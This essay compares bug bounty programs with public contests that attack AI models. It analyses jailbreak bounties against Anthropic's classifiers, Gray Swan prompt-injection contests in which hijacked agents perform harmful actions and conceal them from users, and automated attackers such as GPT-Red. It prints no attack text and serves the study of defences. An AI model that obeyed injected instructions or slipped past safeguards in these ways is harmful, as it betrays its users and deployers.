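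The researchers counted how many bugs each newcomer found in their first six months. There were more highly productive newcomers than before, and the increase did not come from a single person. These hunters may have been more skilled than earlier newcomers, worked harder because of the higher rewards, or moved from other companies' programs. The data can't separate these explanations, but the difference matters for anyone copying Google, because if the hunters moved, other companies lost some of the work that Google gained.

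The researchers suggest that the program has two kinds of hunter. "Incidental" hunters come across a flaw while using Google's products or look for flaws as a hobby, and a bigger reward makes little difference to them. "Professional" hunters earn much of their income from bugs and choose their targets accordingly. HackerOne's managers similarly told Sridhar and Ng that beginners who want exposure care least about price and the best hunters care most.

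Small companies could be at a disadvantage because rich ones can outbid them for the best hunters. Google pays some established hunters a retainer, and one top HackerOne hunter told Sridhar and Ng that he found this attractive. Mickos, HackerOne's chief executive, was less worried. He said hunters need at least two or three years to build a strong reputation, and smaller companies can work with them during that time.

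### Bounties and salaries

*An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013), the oldest detailed comparison between bounties and employees, found that the Chrome and Firefox programs had each cost a little under $600,000 over three years. Google had paid 501 bounties for Chrome and Mozilla 190 for Firefox. These bounties accounted for 28% of the patched flaws in Chrome's security advisories and 24% of those in Firefox's.

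According to SecurityWeek's *Bug Bounty Programs More Cost-Effective Than Hiring Security Experts*, the Chrome program cost $485 a day and the Firefox program $658. Finifter and colleagues put the cost of one developer on a browser security team at about $500 a day, assuming a $100,000 salary and 50% overhead. For about the price of one employee, Google paid 371 bounties for flaws in stable versions of Chrome, while its most productive internal bug finder had found 263.

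This was good value, particularly because the comparison is with Google's best bug finder. But the daily figures cover only rewards and leave out the time that staff spent checking reports. The programs also relied on employees to fix what hunters found, and about three-quarters of the patched flaws came from other sources. The study is therefore better evidence for adding a bounty program to a security team than for replacing the team with one.

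Google also paid less per bug than Mozilla, an average of about $1,160 compared with a flat $3,000. Google paid $500 or $1,000 for most bugs and up to $10,000 for a few, and the chance of a large reward may have attracted hunters who mostly earned small ones. But Firefox had many more critical flaws, which Finifter and colleagues attribute to differences in how the browsers were built, so the two companies were not paying for equally serious bugs.

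### Public and invitation-only programs

A public program has on average 3.5 times as many hunters as a private one but receives roughly ten times as many invalid reports, according to HackerOne figures that Sridhar and Ng cite. In their own regression, public programs received only about one more valid report a month than private ones, after allowing for factors such as age, pay and fame. (The results table calls this variable "private", but the text says that it marks public programs.)

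One more report a month would take the median program from four to five. If 3.5 times as many hunters find only 25% more bugs, the number of bugs found grows as the number of hunters raised to a power of about 0.2, far below the 1.10 that Maillart and colleagues found across public programs. Part of the difference may be that platforms invite hunters with good records, so the people who join when a program opens are on average less skilled. The estimate of one extra report is also uncertain. When Sridhar and Ng gave each program its own baseline, it grew to 5.6 reports a month, with a margin of error of about 14 either way.

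Uber tested its bug bounty program with invited hunters before opening it to everyone in March 2016. In *Welcome All Bug Bounty Hunters* (2016), it reported that over 200 hunters had found nearly 100 bugs in the private trial, which lasted nine months according to Fortune (2016). Uber (2016) counted 161 flaws found and fixed in the first 100 days of the public program.

| Uber's program | Private trial | First 100 days in public |
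|---|---|---|
| Length | 9 months | 100 days |
| Flaws | nearly 100 | 161 |
| Flaws per 100 days | about 37 | 161 |

Flaws came in more than four times as fast after Uber opened its program. The invited hunters had found fewer than half as many bugs as there were hunters, so over half of them must have found nothing, and an invitation did not guarantee much searching. But the figures for the public program come from its launch, when programs usually receive the most reports. Uber had also published a "treasure map" of how its websites and apps worked and offered up to $10,000 for critical flaws. Uber later told the US Senate that its program had helped it resolve more than 800 flaws, and the first 100 days account for about a fifth of them.

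The public program was also much noisier. Uber received 2,030 reports in those 100 days, or nearly 13 for each flaw it fixed. About 20% were duplicates, and the company put its signal-to-noise ratio at about 1 to 6.

### The cost of triage

Someone has to read all of these reports. Laszka, Zhao and colleagues, in *The Rules of Engagement for Bug Bounty Programs*, cite figures showing that 35–55% of reports were invalid, depending on the platform. They add that in Google's program and on Bugcrowd, duplicates outnumbered valid reports. An organisation can estimate what it really pays for a bug as follows:

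cost per bug = bounty + (cost of checking one report ÷ share of reports that lead to a bug)

Suppose that checking a report costs $100 in staff time. The following table applies this invented price to three real records, which define a successful report slightly differently:

| Record | Successful reports | Reports for each success | Checking cost for each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| HackerOne, March 2026 | about 25% valid | 4 | $400 |
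| Uber, first 100 days in public | 8% led to a fix | 13 | $1,300 |
| Google, Facebook and GitHub, in *Fixing a Hole* | 4–5% earned payment | 20–25 | $2,000–2,500 |

Uber paid hunters an average of about $2,100 for each flaw it fixed, so triage at $100 a report would have added about 60% to the cost. Triage adds proportionally more when bounties are small. Suppose a private program receives four valid and four invalid reports a month, then opens to the public and receives five valid and 40 invalid ones. The organisation now checks 37 more reports to learn of one more bug. That costs $3,700, about ten times the median bounty of $367 in Sridhar and Ng's data.

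A larger crowd is still worthwhile if the extra bug it finds is serious enough. But an organisation that can't keep up with its reports may overlook that bug or take weeks to reach it, and duplicates accumulate in the meantime. A small team may therefore benefit more from 50 invited hunters than from 500 strangers, even if the strangers would find more bugs.

Programs can reduce their triage load and still stay open to everyone. Many list the minor flaws they won't pay for, and some ban or limit automated scanners because these produce so many false alarms. Laszka and colleagues found that programs with longer rules had resolved more bugs, but the link almost disappeared once they accounted for specific clauses, such as those on duplicates and public disclosure. They also measured resolved bugs rather than avoided invalid reports, so the study can't show how much triage these rules save.

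Another approach is to make hunters do more of the checking. Mozilla's *Bug Bounty Program Updates 2026* (2026) announced that reports must include a simple, reproducible test case to earn a bounty. This discourages guesses, which are a growing problem now that AI can write a plausible report in seconds. It may also discourage beginners who have noticed a real flaw but can't demonstrate it.

### Hiring the best hunters

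Triage costs are a major argument for relying on a few experts. According to Trail of Bits's summary, *Fixing a Hole*, the study of HackerOne and Facebook hunters, recommends three ways to keep the most productive ones: admitting hunters by invitation only, paying more for each further valid report, and giving talented hunters grants even if they find nothing. Trail of Bits replies that this is hardly different from paying a consulting firm to examine the code, and that a contract gives the organisation more control. The company sells such examinations, so it has an interest in recommending them, but a contract does remove most duplicate and invalid reports.

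Whether hiring saves money depends on how many more bugs a hunter would find as an employee. Facebook's top seven hunters each found about ten bugs a year and earned around $34,000, or $3,300 a bug. At the $150,000 a year that Finifter and colleagues assumed for an employee, each would have to find about 46 bugs a year to cost as little per bug. If triage adds $2,000–2,500 to the cost of every bounty, 26 to 28 bugs would be enough. Someone who hunts only in the evenings might find that many in a full-time job, unless the easy bugs in her speciality ran out first.

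Two objections that Maillart and colleagues raised to Uber's hiring plan also apply here: hunters are not interchangeable, and those who expect no job offer may lose interest. Maillart and colleagues also noted that selecting hunters for a private program is costly and shrinks the pool. Trail of Bits itself sees a problem with invitation-only programs, asking how hunters can earn an invitation without first having a chance to build a reputation.

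A company can open its program to everyone and still offer extra incentives to experts. Uber let anyone report bugs and created a loyalty scheme for hunters with at least four accepted bugs, to encourage them to "dig deep". Google combines an open program with grants for its top hunters. An open program can also help a company find people to hire. By 2013, Google and Mozilla had each hired at least three successful hunters, according to SecurityWeek.

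Mozilla doesn't seem to have driven other bug hunters away by hiring a few of its best. It paid for 348 Firefox bugs from 2017 to 2019, compared with 190 in the three years that Finifter and colleagues studied, and the average payment was slightly lower, at $2,775. Firefox had changed a great deal in between, and more people were hunting for bugs, so the program might have grown even faster without the hires.

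## What have large public contests to break AI models found?

AI developers also have to choose between a few experts and an open crowd, and several have invited the public to attack their models. In the two contests with the most detailed results, participants broke every model. But most of the successful attacks repeated one another, and in one contest about a tenth of the participants produced nearly 90% of the successful attacks.

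These contests are a form of red teaming, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its failures. In some, contestants write jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model do what its developer trained or set it to refuse. In others, they write prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in an email, web page or file for an AI agent to read. Public contests date back at least to 2023, the year of HackAPrompt and the Generative Red Team challenge at the hacking conference DEF CON.

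### How counting AI failures differs from counting bugs

A hunter who finds a flaw in a website can usually reproduce it on demand, but an attack on an AI model can work once and then fail because the model may respond differently to the same input. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) reran successful attacks from a public contest against the same models, and some no longer worked.

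Suppose an attack works 5% of the time. Someone who tries it once will probably give up, but someone who tries it 20 times has a 64% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>). A contest with more attempts will therefore record more successful attacks even if nobody has a new idea.

A contest also needs a judge to decide which attempts succeeded. With hundreds of thousands of attempts, the judge is usually a program or another AI model, and even a low error rate matters when real successes are rare. If participants submit 50 successful attempts and 10,000 failed ones, a judge that wrongly passes one in 200 of the failed attempts will add 50 false successes, doubling the number of recorded successes.

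It is also unclear when two successful attacks should count as the same. Bugcrowd's rule of one bug per code change doesn't help, because a developer can't usually fix a jailbreak by changing one line. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues studied, 63 nearly identical attacks worked across 21 scenarios and nine models. These could count as 63 failures, 21 failures, or one weakness the models share.

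In a contest, unlike a bounty, the models usually stay the same and many people can earn credit for the same failure, which inflates the number of successes. Organisers can also log failed attempts, which are missing from bounty records.

### Anthropic's invited bounty

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran an invitation-only bounty on HackerOne before opening a similar test to everyone. It was testing the defence described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), which uses additional AI models, called classifiers, to check Claude's inputs and outputs and block harmful content.

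Anthropic chose 405 people from 800 applicants, based on their experience, available time and ethical judgement. About 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and triggered the classifiers at least three times. They tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. The top reward, $15,000, was for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to all ten questions.

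An AI grader compared each answer with those of a model without safeguards and counted it as a success if it scored at least half as well. None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions, and only nine succeeded on more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required about as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report succeeded on more than five questions, and no participant succeeded on more than six across all their reports.

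Together, the participants answered all ten questions at the half-detail standard, but none of them did so alone. Four reports contained answers to the hardest question, and more than 30 contained answers to the easiest.

Simon Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, criticised Anthropic for focusing on universal jailbreaks, since a method that gets answers to only some of the questions still reveals a gap in the defences. Sharma and colleagues argue that someone without expertise would need reliable help with nearly every step of a dangerous process. In a simplified model, they give an attacker a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. With ten independent steps, the chance of getting all ten would be 0.6% (0.6<sup>10</sup>). But an attacker could also combine several people's methods, and the group's results suggest this would help.

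The group's results may exaggerate the danger, though. Sharma and colleagues found that the most successful reports mainly exploited the grading, and they believe many high-scoring answers were much less useful than an unguarded model's. One report appeared to contain a universal jailbreak, but it relied on a deployment error by Anthropic that let some text through after a classifier had flagged it. Anthropic did not count this as a jailbreak, though an ordinary bounty program might well have paid for it as a bug.

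### Anthropic's public demo

In February 2025, Anthropic let anyone attack a Claude model guarded by classifiers. Anthropic's blog post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that one team of two found a universal jailbreak.

| | Invited bounty | Public demo |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 183 active | 339 |
| Length | two months | seven days |
| Estimated time spent | 4,720 hours | 3,700 hours |
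| Forbidden questions | ten, on four kinds of danger | eight, on chemical weapons |
| Feedback | after a submission, usually with one retry | from an automatic grader |
| Universal jailbreaks | 0 | 1 |
| Total paid | $95,000 | $55,000 |

The invited group, which failed, and the open crowd, which succeeded, were probably attacking different defences. The invited group faced a prototype that refused about 44% of ordinary requests, too many for practical use. By the time of the open demo, Anthropic had developed a version that refused only 0.38 percentage points more requests than Claude did without classifiers. The demo also used different questions, and its grader gave faster feedback.

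The difference could also be luck. If people find one universal jailbreak in every 3,700 hours on average, a group that searches for 4,720 hours still has a 28% chance of finding none. The public crowd was larger but spent less time in total, because each person spent about 11 hours on average, compared with 26 in the bounty.

Nobody passed all eight levels of the demo in the first five days, and only four people did in the last two. One used the universal jailbreak, and another used a method that Anthropic considered borderline universal. The other two used methods that Anthropic did not consider universal.

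Anthropic did not publish when the four joined or how long each spent, so we can't tell whether they joined late and succeeded where earlier participants had failed, or had kept trying since the start. It had also announced cash prizes on the third day, which may have attracted new people or encouraged existing participants to work harder. The figure of 339 participants seems to leave out people who tried but never passed the first question.

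The grader also made some mistakes, but probably not enough to change the overall result. It refused to grade about 1% of submissions. Anthropic estimated that rerunning the grader would have changed the outcome for only 0.26% of all submissions.

Anthropic later tested a newer version of its classifiers with help from HackerOne. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 1,700 hours of red teaming found no attack that got the model to answer all eight questions in full detail. This is encouraging but doesn't show that the newer defence is stronger, because at the public demo's rate of one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours, 1,700 hours would produce none about 63% of the time.

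### The Gray Swan contest of 2025

A much larger crowd took part in a contest that the security company Gray Swan and the UK government's AI Security Institute ran in March and April 2025. Participants attacked 22 models acting as agents with simulated tools, pursuing 44 goals such as getting a medical assistant to reveal another patient's records (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*).

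Depending on the goal, the judge was a program that checked the agent's actions, a majority vote of three AI models, or both. Participants could appeal to a stronger model and then to people at the UK institute. Zou and colleagues still found some successes that met the written criteria but not their intent. They give examples but no error rate.

In the contest that Zou and colleagues describe, almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 (3.4%) succeeded. They also report an average success rate of 12.7%, apparently counting sessions rather than individual attempts. Contests may therefore report very different success rates because they define an attempt differently.

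Participants broke all 22 models on all 44 goals. They broke each of the 968 combinations of model and goal about 64 times on average. If we count each combination as one bug, more than 98% of the successes were duplicates.

A single person could find nearly all of these "bugs". Gray Swan (2025) reports that the top five participants each had exactly 924 unique breaks. Since 924 is 21 × 44, they had probably each achieved all 44 goals on 21 of the models and reached the most breaks the scoring allowed. If so, each of them covered 95% of the combinations alone. A larger crowd could add almost nothing by this measure, although other participants may have found different ways of achieving the same goals.

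Without this apparent limit on scores, success might have been more concentrated, because the most active people could have pulled further ahead. The top ten people, about 0.5% of participants, had about 14% of the successes, if the contest's total counts them in the same way. They won about 31% of the $171,800 in prizes, and more than 90% of participants won nothing. The study doesn't break successes down by participant, so the rest of the distribution is unknown.

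### How much came from effort?

A later Gray Swan contest, which Dziemian and colleagues analysed, shows how much success depends on effort. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes by attacking 13 models with instructions hidden in material that an agent would read. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if a program confirmed that the agent had carried out the harmful action and an AI judge found that the agent's reply gave the user no sign of it.

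Participants made 271,588 attempts and had 8,648 successes. The top 50 people accounted for about 88% of both. If the same 50 people led both rankings, the average figures would be:

| | Top 50 | Other 414 |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per person | 4,780 | 79 |
| Successes per person | 152 | 2.5 |
| Share of attempts that succeeded | 3.2% | 3.2% |

This is much more concentrated than the bounty records in *Fixing a Hole*, where the top 7% of hunters earned 39% of the bounties. Dziemian and colleagues could also count attempts, and the most successful people seem to have succeeded more because they tried more, not because their attempts were better. This supports the view that differences in hours worked could explain much of the concentration in bounties.

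Success rates can hide differences in skill, however, because someone who chooses harder models will have a lower rate. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in 8.5% of attempts and in all 37 scenarios of the main contest, while Claude Opus 4.5 failed in 0.5% of attempts and in only 13 scenarios. The 44 attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 that the researchers retested on other models worked 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. Attacks that had worked on the weaker Qwen3 VL almost never worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A person with a few successes against the hardest model may therefore have found something more important than someone with hundreds against the easiest.

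Other contests show less about how success was distributed among participants. In Microsoft's LLMail-Inject, 839 people sent 208,095 different attacks to a simulated email assistant. An attack succeeded if it got past the defences and made the assistant take a specific unauthorised action. Microsoft offered $10,000 in prizes to the highest-scoring teams (*Announcing the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge LLMail-Inject*, 2024). The organisers have released all the submissions, so researchers could study how concentrated success was and check for new kinds of attack.

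HackerOne's contest had more than 200 players, and its results were very different. According to HackerOne's *Inside the AI Red Teaming CTF*, about a third of the players solved every task, while many solved very few. About 98% of active players completed the first task and 34% completed the last. When so many people finish, the results can't show how much the best players differ in skill. The contest's tasks may also have been much easier than breaking a well-defended model.

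### New kinds of failure or more of the same?

As the later Gray Swan contest went on, successes against every model rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, whereas finds in a bounty program usually slow down over time.

The number of successes could have risen steadily even if participants had stopped finding new weaknesses. Gray Swan removed exact copies of an attack on the same model and scenario, but an attack counted again if someone changed a few words. If one person found a method that works 3% of the time and spent three weeks sending slightly different versions of it, the number of successes would rise in a straight line, but the organisers would learn about only one weakness.

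Much of what worked was already familiar. Dziemian and colleagues used AI models to sort the attacks into 27 strategies, most of which succeeded about 3% or 4% of the time. The most successful closely resembled one that Zou and colleagues had identified as common in the 2025 contest. Dziemian and colleagues describe the second and third most successful as classic methods widely discussed in earlier research.

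A few people found unusually powerful attacks. Dziemian and colleagues identified five families of similar attacks that worked across several scenarios and models. Four of the families each came from a single person, and the fifth came from nine people. For some models, successes rose sharply around the time participants discovered attacks that worked widely. A larger crowd may have helped here, because each extra person was another chance to find such an attack.

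However, the researchers grouped attacks by how similar their text was. If two people used the same idea in different words, their attacks could end up in different families, while one person's reworded copies would be grouped together. Four families with one author each are therefore weaker evidence of originality than they seem. The researchers also warn that participants may have started from the same known techniques.

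A challenge in Singapore suggests that who takes part can matter as much as how many do. *SG AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Key Observations* (2026), published by IMDA, the country's media and technology regulator, compares attempts to make a model reveal protected information in two languages. Success in English took 1.09 hours and 58 techniques, while a simple question in Khmer, the main language of Cambodia, worked immediately. A large crowd of English speakers might never have noticed this weakness, which one Khmer speaker could find in seconds. This is only one comparison, and IMDA planned to publish its detailed findings later in 2026.

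Neither Gray Swan study compares people who joined early with those who joined late, so neither can show whether newcomers succeeded where others had failed. Organisers could test this by recording when each person joined and which models and scenarios nobody had broken by then. If newcomers broke more of these than experienced participants with the same number of attempts, recruiting them would be worthwhile even if they had few successes overall.

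Repeated contests could also show whether new kinds of failure keep appearing. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds of the later Gray Swan contest in early 2026, April, June, July and August. It also describes a three-week public bounty for prompt injections against the versions of agents that customers use. Gray Swan planned new scenarios and newer models for each round, so a change in the success rate would be hard to interpret on its own. A better test would be to try all the earlier attacks on the new models first, then count how many of the crowd's successful attacks used a method that had not appeared before.

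## When crowds and experts attack the same AI model, who finds more?

We can tell whether other attackers would have broken more than the crowd in a contest only by testing them on the same targets. In 2025, a crowd beat an automated search, though the crowd had hundreds of people and the program ran only once. By July 2026, a model trained to attack other models was succeeding far more often than human contestants had. There is less evidence comparing crowds with human experts, and the results depend heavily on how long each side works.

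### Anthropic's crowd workers

One of the first large studies had no expert group, but its results hint at what a crowd can miss. Anthropic paid 324 crowd workers in the United States to try to get harmful replies from its models, and they made 38,961 attempts. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, report that about 50 of the workers made about 80% of the attempts, and that some workers were much more effective than others. The number of attempts was a poor guide to skill because most workers earned a fixed amount for every five conversations. Some of them repeatedly used the same template with different words.

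Anthropic's staff also tested the models informally and found successful kinds of attack that were missing from the crowd's data. None of the workers asked for harmful computer code, although the models had been trained on code. Ganguli and colleagues suggest that a group with more domain experts might have done so. The workers may therefore have tended to try the same kinds of attack, but the staff also knew the models better. Ganguli and colleagues don't report how long the staff spent or which of the crowd's attacks the staff missed.

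People also disagreed about which attacks had worked. When three reviewers rated a sample of 1,000 conversations, their agreement with one another and with the original attacker was only 0.32, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the five-point ratings to success or failure. If a crowd and a group of experts each judged their own attacks, a difference in their success rates could reflect different standards.

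### A crowd against an automated search

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, set people and programs against the same defences. They ran a contest with over 500 participants and $14,600 in prizes for the top seven, plus $200 for the shortest successful attack on each challenge. They also built a search program in which one AI model proposes attacks, another scores them, and the program develops the most promising ones. The two sides faced the same combination of task, model and defence in 29 scenarios:

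| Attacker | Scenarios broken |
|---|---|
| All participants together | 100% |
| Best of the three people who tried every scenario | 75% |
| Automated search | 69% |
| The other two people who tried every scenario | less than 69% each |

The best person broke about two more scenarios than the program. The crowd's lead was much larger, but a scenario counted as broken if any participant succeeded. Up to about 500 people tried each one, so even if each person had only a small chance of success, it could be nearly certain that someone would succeed.

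The program ran once on each scenario and could query the target up to 800 times. Nasr and colleagues expect several independent runs to do better, although the scenarios where the first run failed were probably the harder ones.

The paper also reports that the crowd needed fewer queries than the program, but it seems to count queries per person rather than the crowd's total. With a limit of 50 queries each, 300 people could make up to 15,000 in total.

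Other differences held the crowd back. Participants did not know which defences they faced, or whether there were any, while the program received suspicion scores from some of the defences for each attack. The scoring also favoured short attacks, so participants had a reason to keep shortening one that already worked instead of moving on to another scenario. The result is good evidence that many people together can break things that one person or one run of a program cannot, but it doesn't show which side was more efficient.

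### Scripts against typing

Users who automated their attacks succeeded more often on Crucible, a website where people try to break AI systems in a series of puzzles. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 puzzles. They counted each user's work on one puzzle as a case, and called it automated if the user ran a script at any point. Users solved 69.5% of the automated cases and 47.6% of the manual ones. Only about 5% of cases were automated.

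Much of this gap could come from the number of attempts. Mulla and colleagues report an average of 472.5 attempts in an automated session and 8.0 in a manual one. The first figure can't be the average for all 868 sessions they classed as automated, because those sessions would then contain more attempts than the whole dataset. If the manual average is right, the automated sessions averaged about 72 attempts. About 2% of all attempts succeeded. If every attempt, automated or manual, had that chance, eight attempts would produce at least one success 15% of the time, and 72 would do so 77% of the time.

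The way the researchers identified automation adds to the problem. They started by labelling every session with more than 1,000 requests as automated and every session with ten or fewer as manual, so someone who lost interest after three tries counted as a manual failure. People who write scripts are probably more skilled and determined than the average visitor. It would be fairer to compare the same people with and without scripts, on puzzles of similar difficulty.

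Successful manual attacks took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 for automated ones. (Mulla and colleagues describe this as about 5.2 times as fast, but their medians give nearly eight.) They warn that the gap is partly a selection effect, because people don't bother to automate a puzzle they can solve by hand in a few minutes. They recommend that people come up with promising ideas and use programs to try many variations. But users who combined manual and automated sessions on a puzzle solved it 63.1% of the time, compared with 76.9% for those who used only scripts. This doesn't refute the advice, since many of those who combined the two may have turned to scripts only after failing by hand.

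### GPT-Red against human contestants

Automated attackers have improved greatly since these studies. OpenAI trained a model called GPT-Red by having it attack other models while they learned to resist. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of the model against OpenAI's GPT-5.1, using scenarios from the late-2025 contest that Dziemian and colleagues analysed. According to OpenAI's announcement, also called *GPT-Red* (2026), GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for people.

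The human figures probably measure different things, so this may not be the complete reversal of the 2025 result that it looks like. Wallace and colleagues call theirs an average success rate, which suggests it describes typical human attacks rather than everything the crowd broke between them. If ten people attack ten scenarios and each breaks a different one, their average is 10% but together they have broken all ten. The 13% therefore shows that GPT-Red is much better than a typical contestant, but not that it would beat several hundred working in parallel.

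Practice on the target also mattered. GPT-Red could test an attack on the target and revise it before submitting a final version. OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-5.5 roughly matched people when it had to write a single attack without testing it, and did much better when it could test. Human contestants could also retry, but the researchers did not match the number of tries. GPT-Red still beat GPT-5.5 when both made the same number of tests, so its training helped too. A full count of GPT-Red's effort would include that training, which used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning behind one of OpenAI's recent GPT-5 models.

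Automated attackers once had a reputation for lacking variety. An older OpenAI post, *Advancing red teaming with people and AI*, said these attackers often repeated known strategies or produced new ones that did not work. Nasr and colleagues likewise noticed no completely new strategy from their search program. GPT-Red found a kind of attack new to its developers, though another team discovered it at about the same time. Wallace and colleagues still caution that people may find new scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red would not. The test could not measure this because it gave GPT-Red the scenarios and goals in advance.

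### What would equal effort mean?

Unequal effort can reverse a comparison between crowds and experts. Suppose that a contestant has a 1% chance of breaking a certain model in an hour, and an expert has a 10% chance:

| Attackers | Total hours | Chance that someone breaks the model |
|---|---|---|
| 500 contestants for one hour each | 500 | 99% |
| Five experts for one hour each | 5 | 41% |
| 50 contestants for one hour each | 50 | 39% |
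| Five experts for ten hours each | 50 | 99% |

Each expert is ten times as effective, but the first two rows alone make the crowd look better. The table is based on the assumption that an expert's tenth hour is as productive as her first. If she runs out of ideas after three hours, adding a new person might help more than another seven hours of her time. The best test would therefore record how many targets each group had broken after every hour, not just at the end.

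An organisation with a fixed budget may care more about how much each group finds for the same money. *Render Before Reading* (2026), a study of defences against prompt injection, used seven expert red teamers hired through a specialist company. They worked for 144 hours in total and cost about $20,000, or $139 an hour. Of the 2,894 attacks they submitted, 386 worked against at least one model, or one success for about every $52 and 22 minutes of work. Anthropic's crowd workers in 2022 earned at least about $15 an hour, so the same money could have bought up to 1,300 hours of their time. An expert would have to find about nine times as much per hour to match the crowd on value, leaving aside wage growth, platform fees and the cost of checking results.

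Public contests can be even cheaper for the organiser, because most participants win nothing and aren't paid for their hours. But we can infer little from this about how efficiently people search.

Equal numbers of attempts would be a poor standard for comparing people and programs, since a program can make hundreds while a person thinks about one. People also adjust their effort to the target. In *IH-Challenge* (2026), 127 paid workers attacked several versions of a model. Each combination of model and task type had a bounty of $30 per assigned worker, split among those who succeeded. The only worker to succeed could earn $510, so hard targets paid the most. The workers made more attempts per task against the better-defended versions, but succeeded less often.

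Even with equal hours and pay, different instructions could produce different results. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 of which relied on people. Time limits ranged from 30 minutes to two weeks, and participants ranged from untrained members of the public to licensed professionals. Some instructions only asked people to make the model behave badly, while others listed detailed categories of harm.

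Feffer and colleagues then gave one AI attacker 45 versions of real instructions and had it make 22,500 attacks on five models. It did better when the instructions named a risk very broadly or very precisely than when they fell in between. Its attacks also succeeded more often when the instructions included examples of harm, and less often when they defined harm explicitly. People may respond differently from the AI attacker. But crowds often receive a one-line request while experts receive a detailed brief, and comparing their results then can't separate the effect of skill from that of the instructions.

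### Where experts have the advantage

"Expert" can mean someone skilled at attacking models or someone who knows the subject the model is discussing. *Don't Listen To Me* (2024) divided participants in a jailbreak study into novices and experts by their own ratings, from 1 to 10, of how much they knew about jailbreaking. Someone with a high score might know nothing about chemistry or medicine. Red-teaming projects often lack subject experts. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) reports interviews with 22 people who study red teaming, none of whom mentioned working on it with specialists from outside computer science.

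Subject experts matter most for judging answers. Some of Anthropic's crowd workers asked the model how to make bombs or illegal drugs, but Ganguli and colleagues did not know whether those workers could tell a working recipe from nonsense. A layperson might mistake a useless answer for a dangerous one, or overlook a short technical remark that would help someone build a weapon.

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to questions like those patients ask. The physicians saw clear differences between the models in accuracy, completeness and potential harm, while the laypeople rated all three favourably and about equally. The ChatGPT answers that physicians thought more accurate and complete tended to be the ones laypeople found harder to understand. Both groups were small, but a larger group of laypeople would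 probably still have missed the differences, because they seemed to be judging something other than medical quality.

Experts can still overlook how ordinary users behave. *MedRiskEval* (2025) describes an exercise in which 80 clinicians, trainees and engineers tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with 376 cases based on clinical notes, and criticizes such exercises for considering only the expert's point of view. Patients leave out symptoms, misuse terms and ask questions a clinician would never need to ask. A medical company could therefore have members of the public write the questions and physicians judge the answers.

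### Do people from different backgrounds find different harms?

Google DeepMind tested whether people are better at exposing a model's prejudice against their own group. In *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), 225 people held 8,360 conversations with a model. Some of the instructions asked participants to elicit hate speech or stereotypes about a particular group, defined by gender, race or both. Members of that group made about half of these attacks, and outsiders made the rest. Their success rates did not differ significantly.

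Background did affect what people considered harmful. Members of the group under attack judged that the model had broken the rules in 45% of conversations. The study's text gives 30% for outsiders, but its table gives 39% overall and 41% for each kind of harm, so the real gap is probably four to six percentage points rather than 15. The difference was clear for hate speech (50% against 41%), but the difference for stereotypes (44% against 41%) could be due to chance.

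Members also objected more often to indirect references and supposedly positive stereotypes, while outsiders objected more often when the user said something offensive and the model failed to challenge it. A company that used only outsiders as judges would therefore have recorded fewer failures from the same conversations.

However, the study assigned each person a group to target, which removed one of the main ways background could affect an attack. In an open contest people choose their own targets, and someone may think of testing for a prejudice only because she has experienced it. The result shows that members and outsiders did about equally well once they knew which group to target. All the conversations were also in English.

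Telling people where to look also had a large effect. Weidinger and colleagues sorted their conversations by theme, along with samples of similar size from Anthropic's crowd and the 2023 challenge at DEF CON. In *STAR*, where participants were asked to look for gender and race bias, it was the theme of 1,013 conversations, compared with 140 of Anthropic's and 45 of DEF CON's. All three exercises neglected requests for advice and recommendations, which made up less than 1% of the red-teaming conversations but 30% of a sample of conversations that real users had flagged as unsatisfactory. Thousands of attempts by varied people can therefore leave a common kind of complaint almost untested. The red teams didn't necessarily miss a serious danger, because users may flag an answer merely for being unhelpful.

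Testing a model for prejudice against one's own group can also be a strain. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), 20 people targeted by stereotypes made 82 attempts in sessions of about 45 minutes, and 52 of the attempts succeeded. Participants reported a heavy mental workload, and the researchers describe the task as emotionally taxing.

Language gives a stronger reason to expect different finds, since people can't easily test a model in a language they don't speak. In late 2024, Singapore's government ran a challenge to look for stereotypes in AI models. *IMDA's AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (Singapore AISI, 2025) counted over 350 participants from nine countries, who tested four models. The models gave racially and culturally offensive answers in English and eight Asian languages, according to Singapore Law Watch's *Landmark Singapore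 study flags racial, cultural, gender biases in AI models*. Someone from outside a culture might have missed some of these answers, either by not asking the question or by not recognising the insult.

The challenge did not separate those two possibilities, and its participants differed in more than culture. The six people who travelled from Japan to the event in Singapore came from universities, a language-model research centre, the national AI safety institute and a deep-learning association, according to the University of Tokyo (2024). Either their technical expertise or their knowledge of Japanese culture could explain what they found.

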